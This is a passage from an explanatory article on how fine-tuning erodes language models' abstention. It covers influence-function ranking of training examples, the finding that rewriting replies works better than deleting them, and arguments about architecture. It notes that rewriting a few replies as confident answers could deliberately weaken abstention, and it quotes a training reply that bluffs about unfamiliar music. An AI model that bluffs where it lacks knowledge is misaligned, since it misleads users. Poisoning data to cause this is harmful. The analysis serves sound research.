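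### Tracing the change to training examples

If fine-tuning weakens abstention, a developer might want to find the responsible examples and delete them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tried this in September with four open-weight models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They ranked the fine-tuning examples with influence functions, which estimate how a small change in the weight of one example would affect the trained model:

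I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

L(z, θ) is the loss on example z, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, and f is the average log-probability of abstaining replies to 300 unanswerable questions. If the score is positive, giving z more weight should make abstention more likely.

In one example with a positive score, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland and is refused because she is fictional. In another, with a negative score, the user asks whether two obscure pieces of music are similar "or not something you know" and gets a bluff about their atmosphere.

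Luo and colleagues then retrained the models after changing 2.5% of the examples. Deleting the supposedly harmful examples or doubling the weight of the helpful ones had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Changing the strength of the weighting didn't help. But when they kept the questions and rewrote the replies as abstentions, the models consistently abstained more often, and the increase was larger than when they rewrote randomly chosen examples. Rewriting the replies as confident answers made the models abstain less, so someone could deliberately weaken abstention by changing a small share of the data.

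The ranking is therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, but it doesn't show that any one example caused the loss by itself. If many examples teach a model to answer confidently, it may still do so after a few are deleted. The improvement was largest on the two kinds of question used for the ranking, those with unknown answers and those with false premises. It was much smaller on questions with missing context, so models don't seem to learn abstention as a single general skill.

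### What the fragility proves

Abstention is easily lost, which suggests that it is often a shallow learned behaviour. Fine-tuning on four hundred questions about invented contracts was enough to remove it from Llama 3 8B. This fits Ackermann and Emanuilov's description of abstention as a token pattern that certain contexts trigger. A model that had learned a general rule to decline when it lacks the facts should not have lost that rule by learning about contracts.

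But other things a model has learned also fade. Kaplan and colleagues' model lost the ability to name the countries of real cities, which doesn't show that a transformer can't store the location of Milan. To suggest a special weakness, abstention would have to fade faster than other skills under the same training, and these studies don't compare the two directly. Even if it did fade faster, the cause might be that the new training data contained many answers and no refusals. None of the studies fine-tuned a model with a different architecture for comparison.

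Prompting also recovers some of the missing behaviour. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt that describes when to abstain. With it, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, without a significant rise in unnecessary abstentions. The prompt did not change the weights, so the models must already have been able to abstain on some of the questions they had answered.

The SEAT experiment provides the strongest evidence against blaming the architecture. Two copies of Llama 3 8B learned the same contracts and differed only in how Shen and colleagues trained them. Afterwards, one abstained on none of the nonsense questions and the other on 95%.
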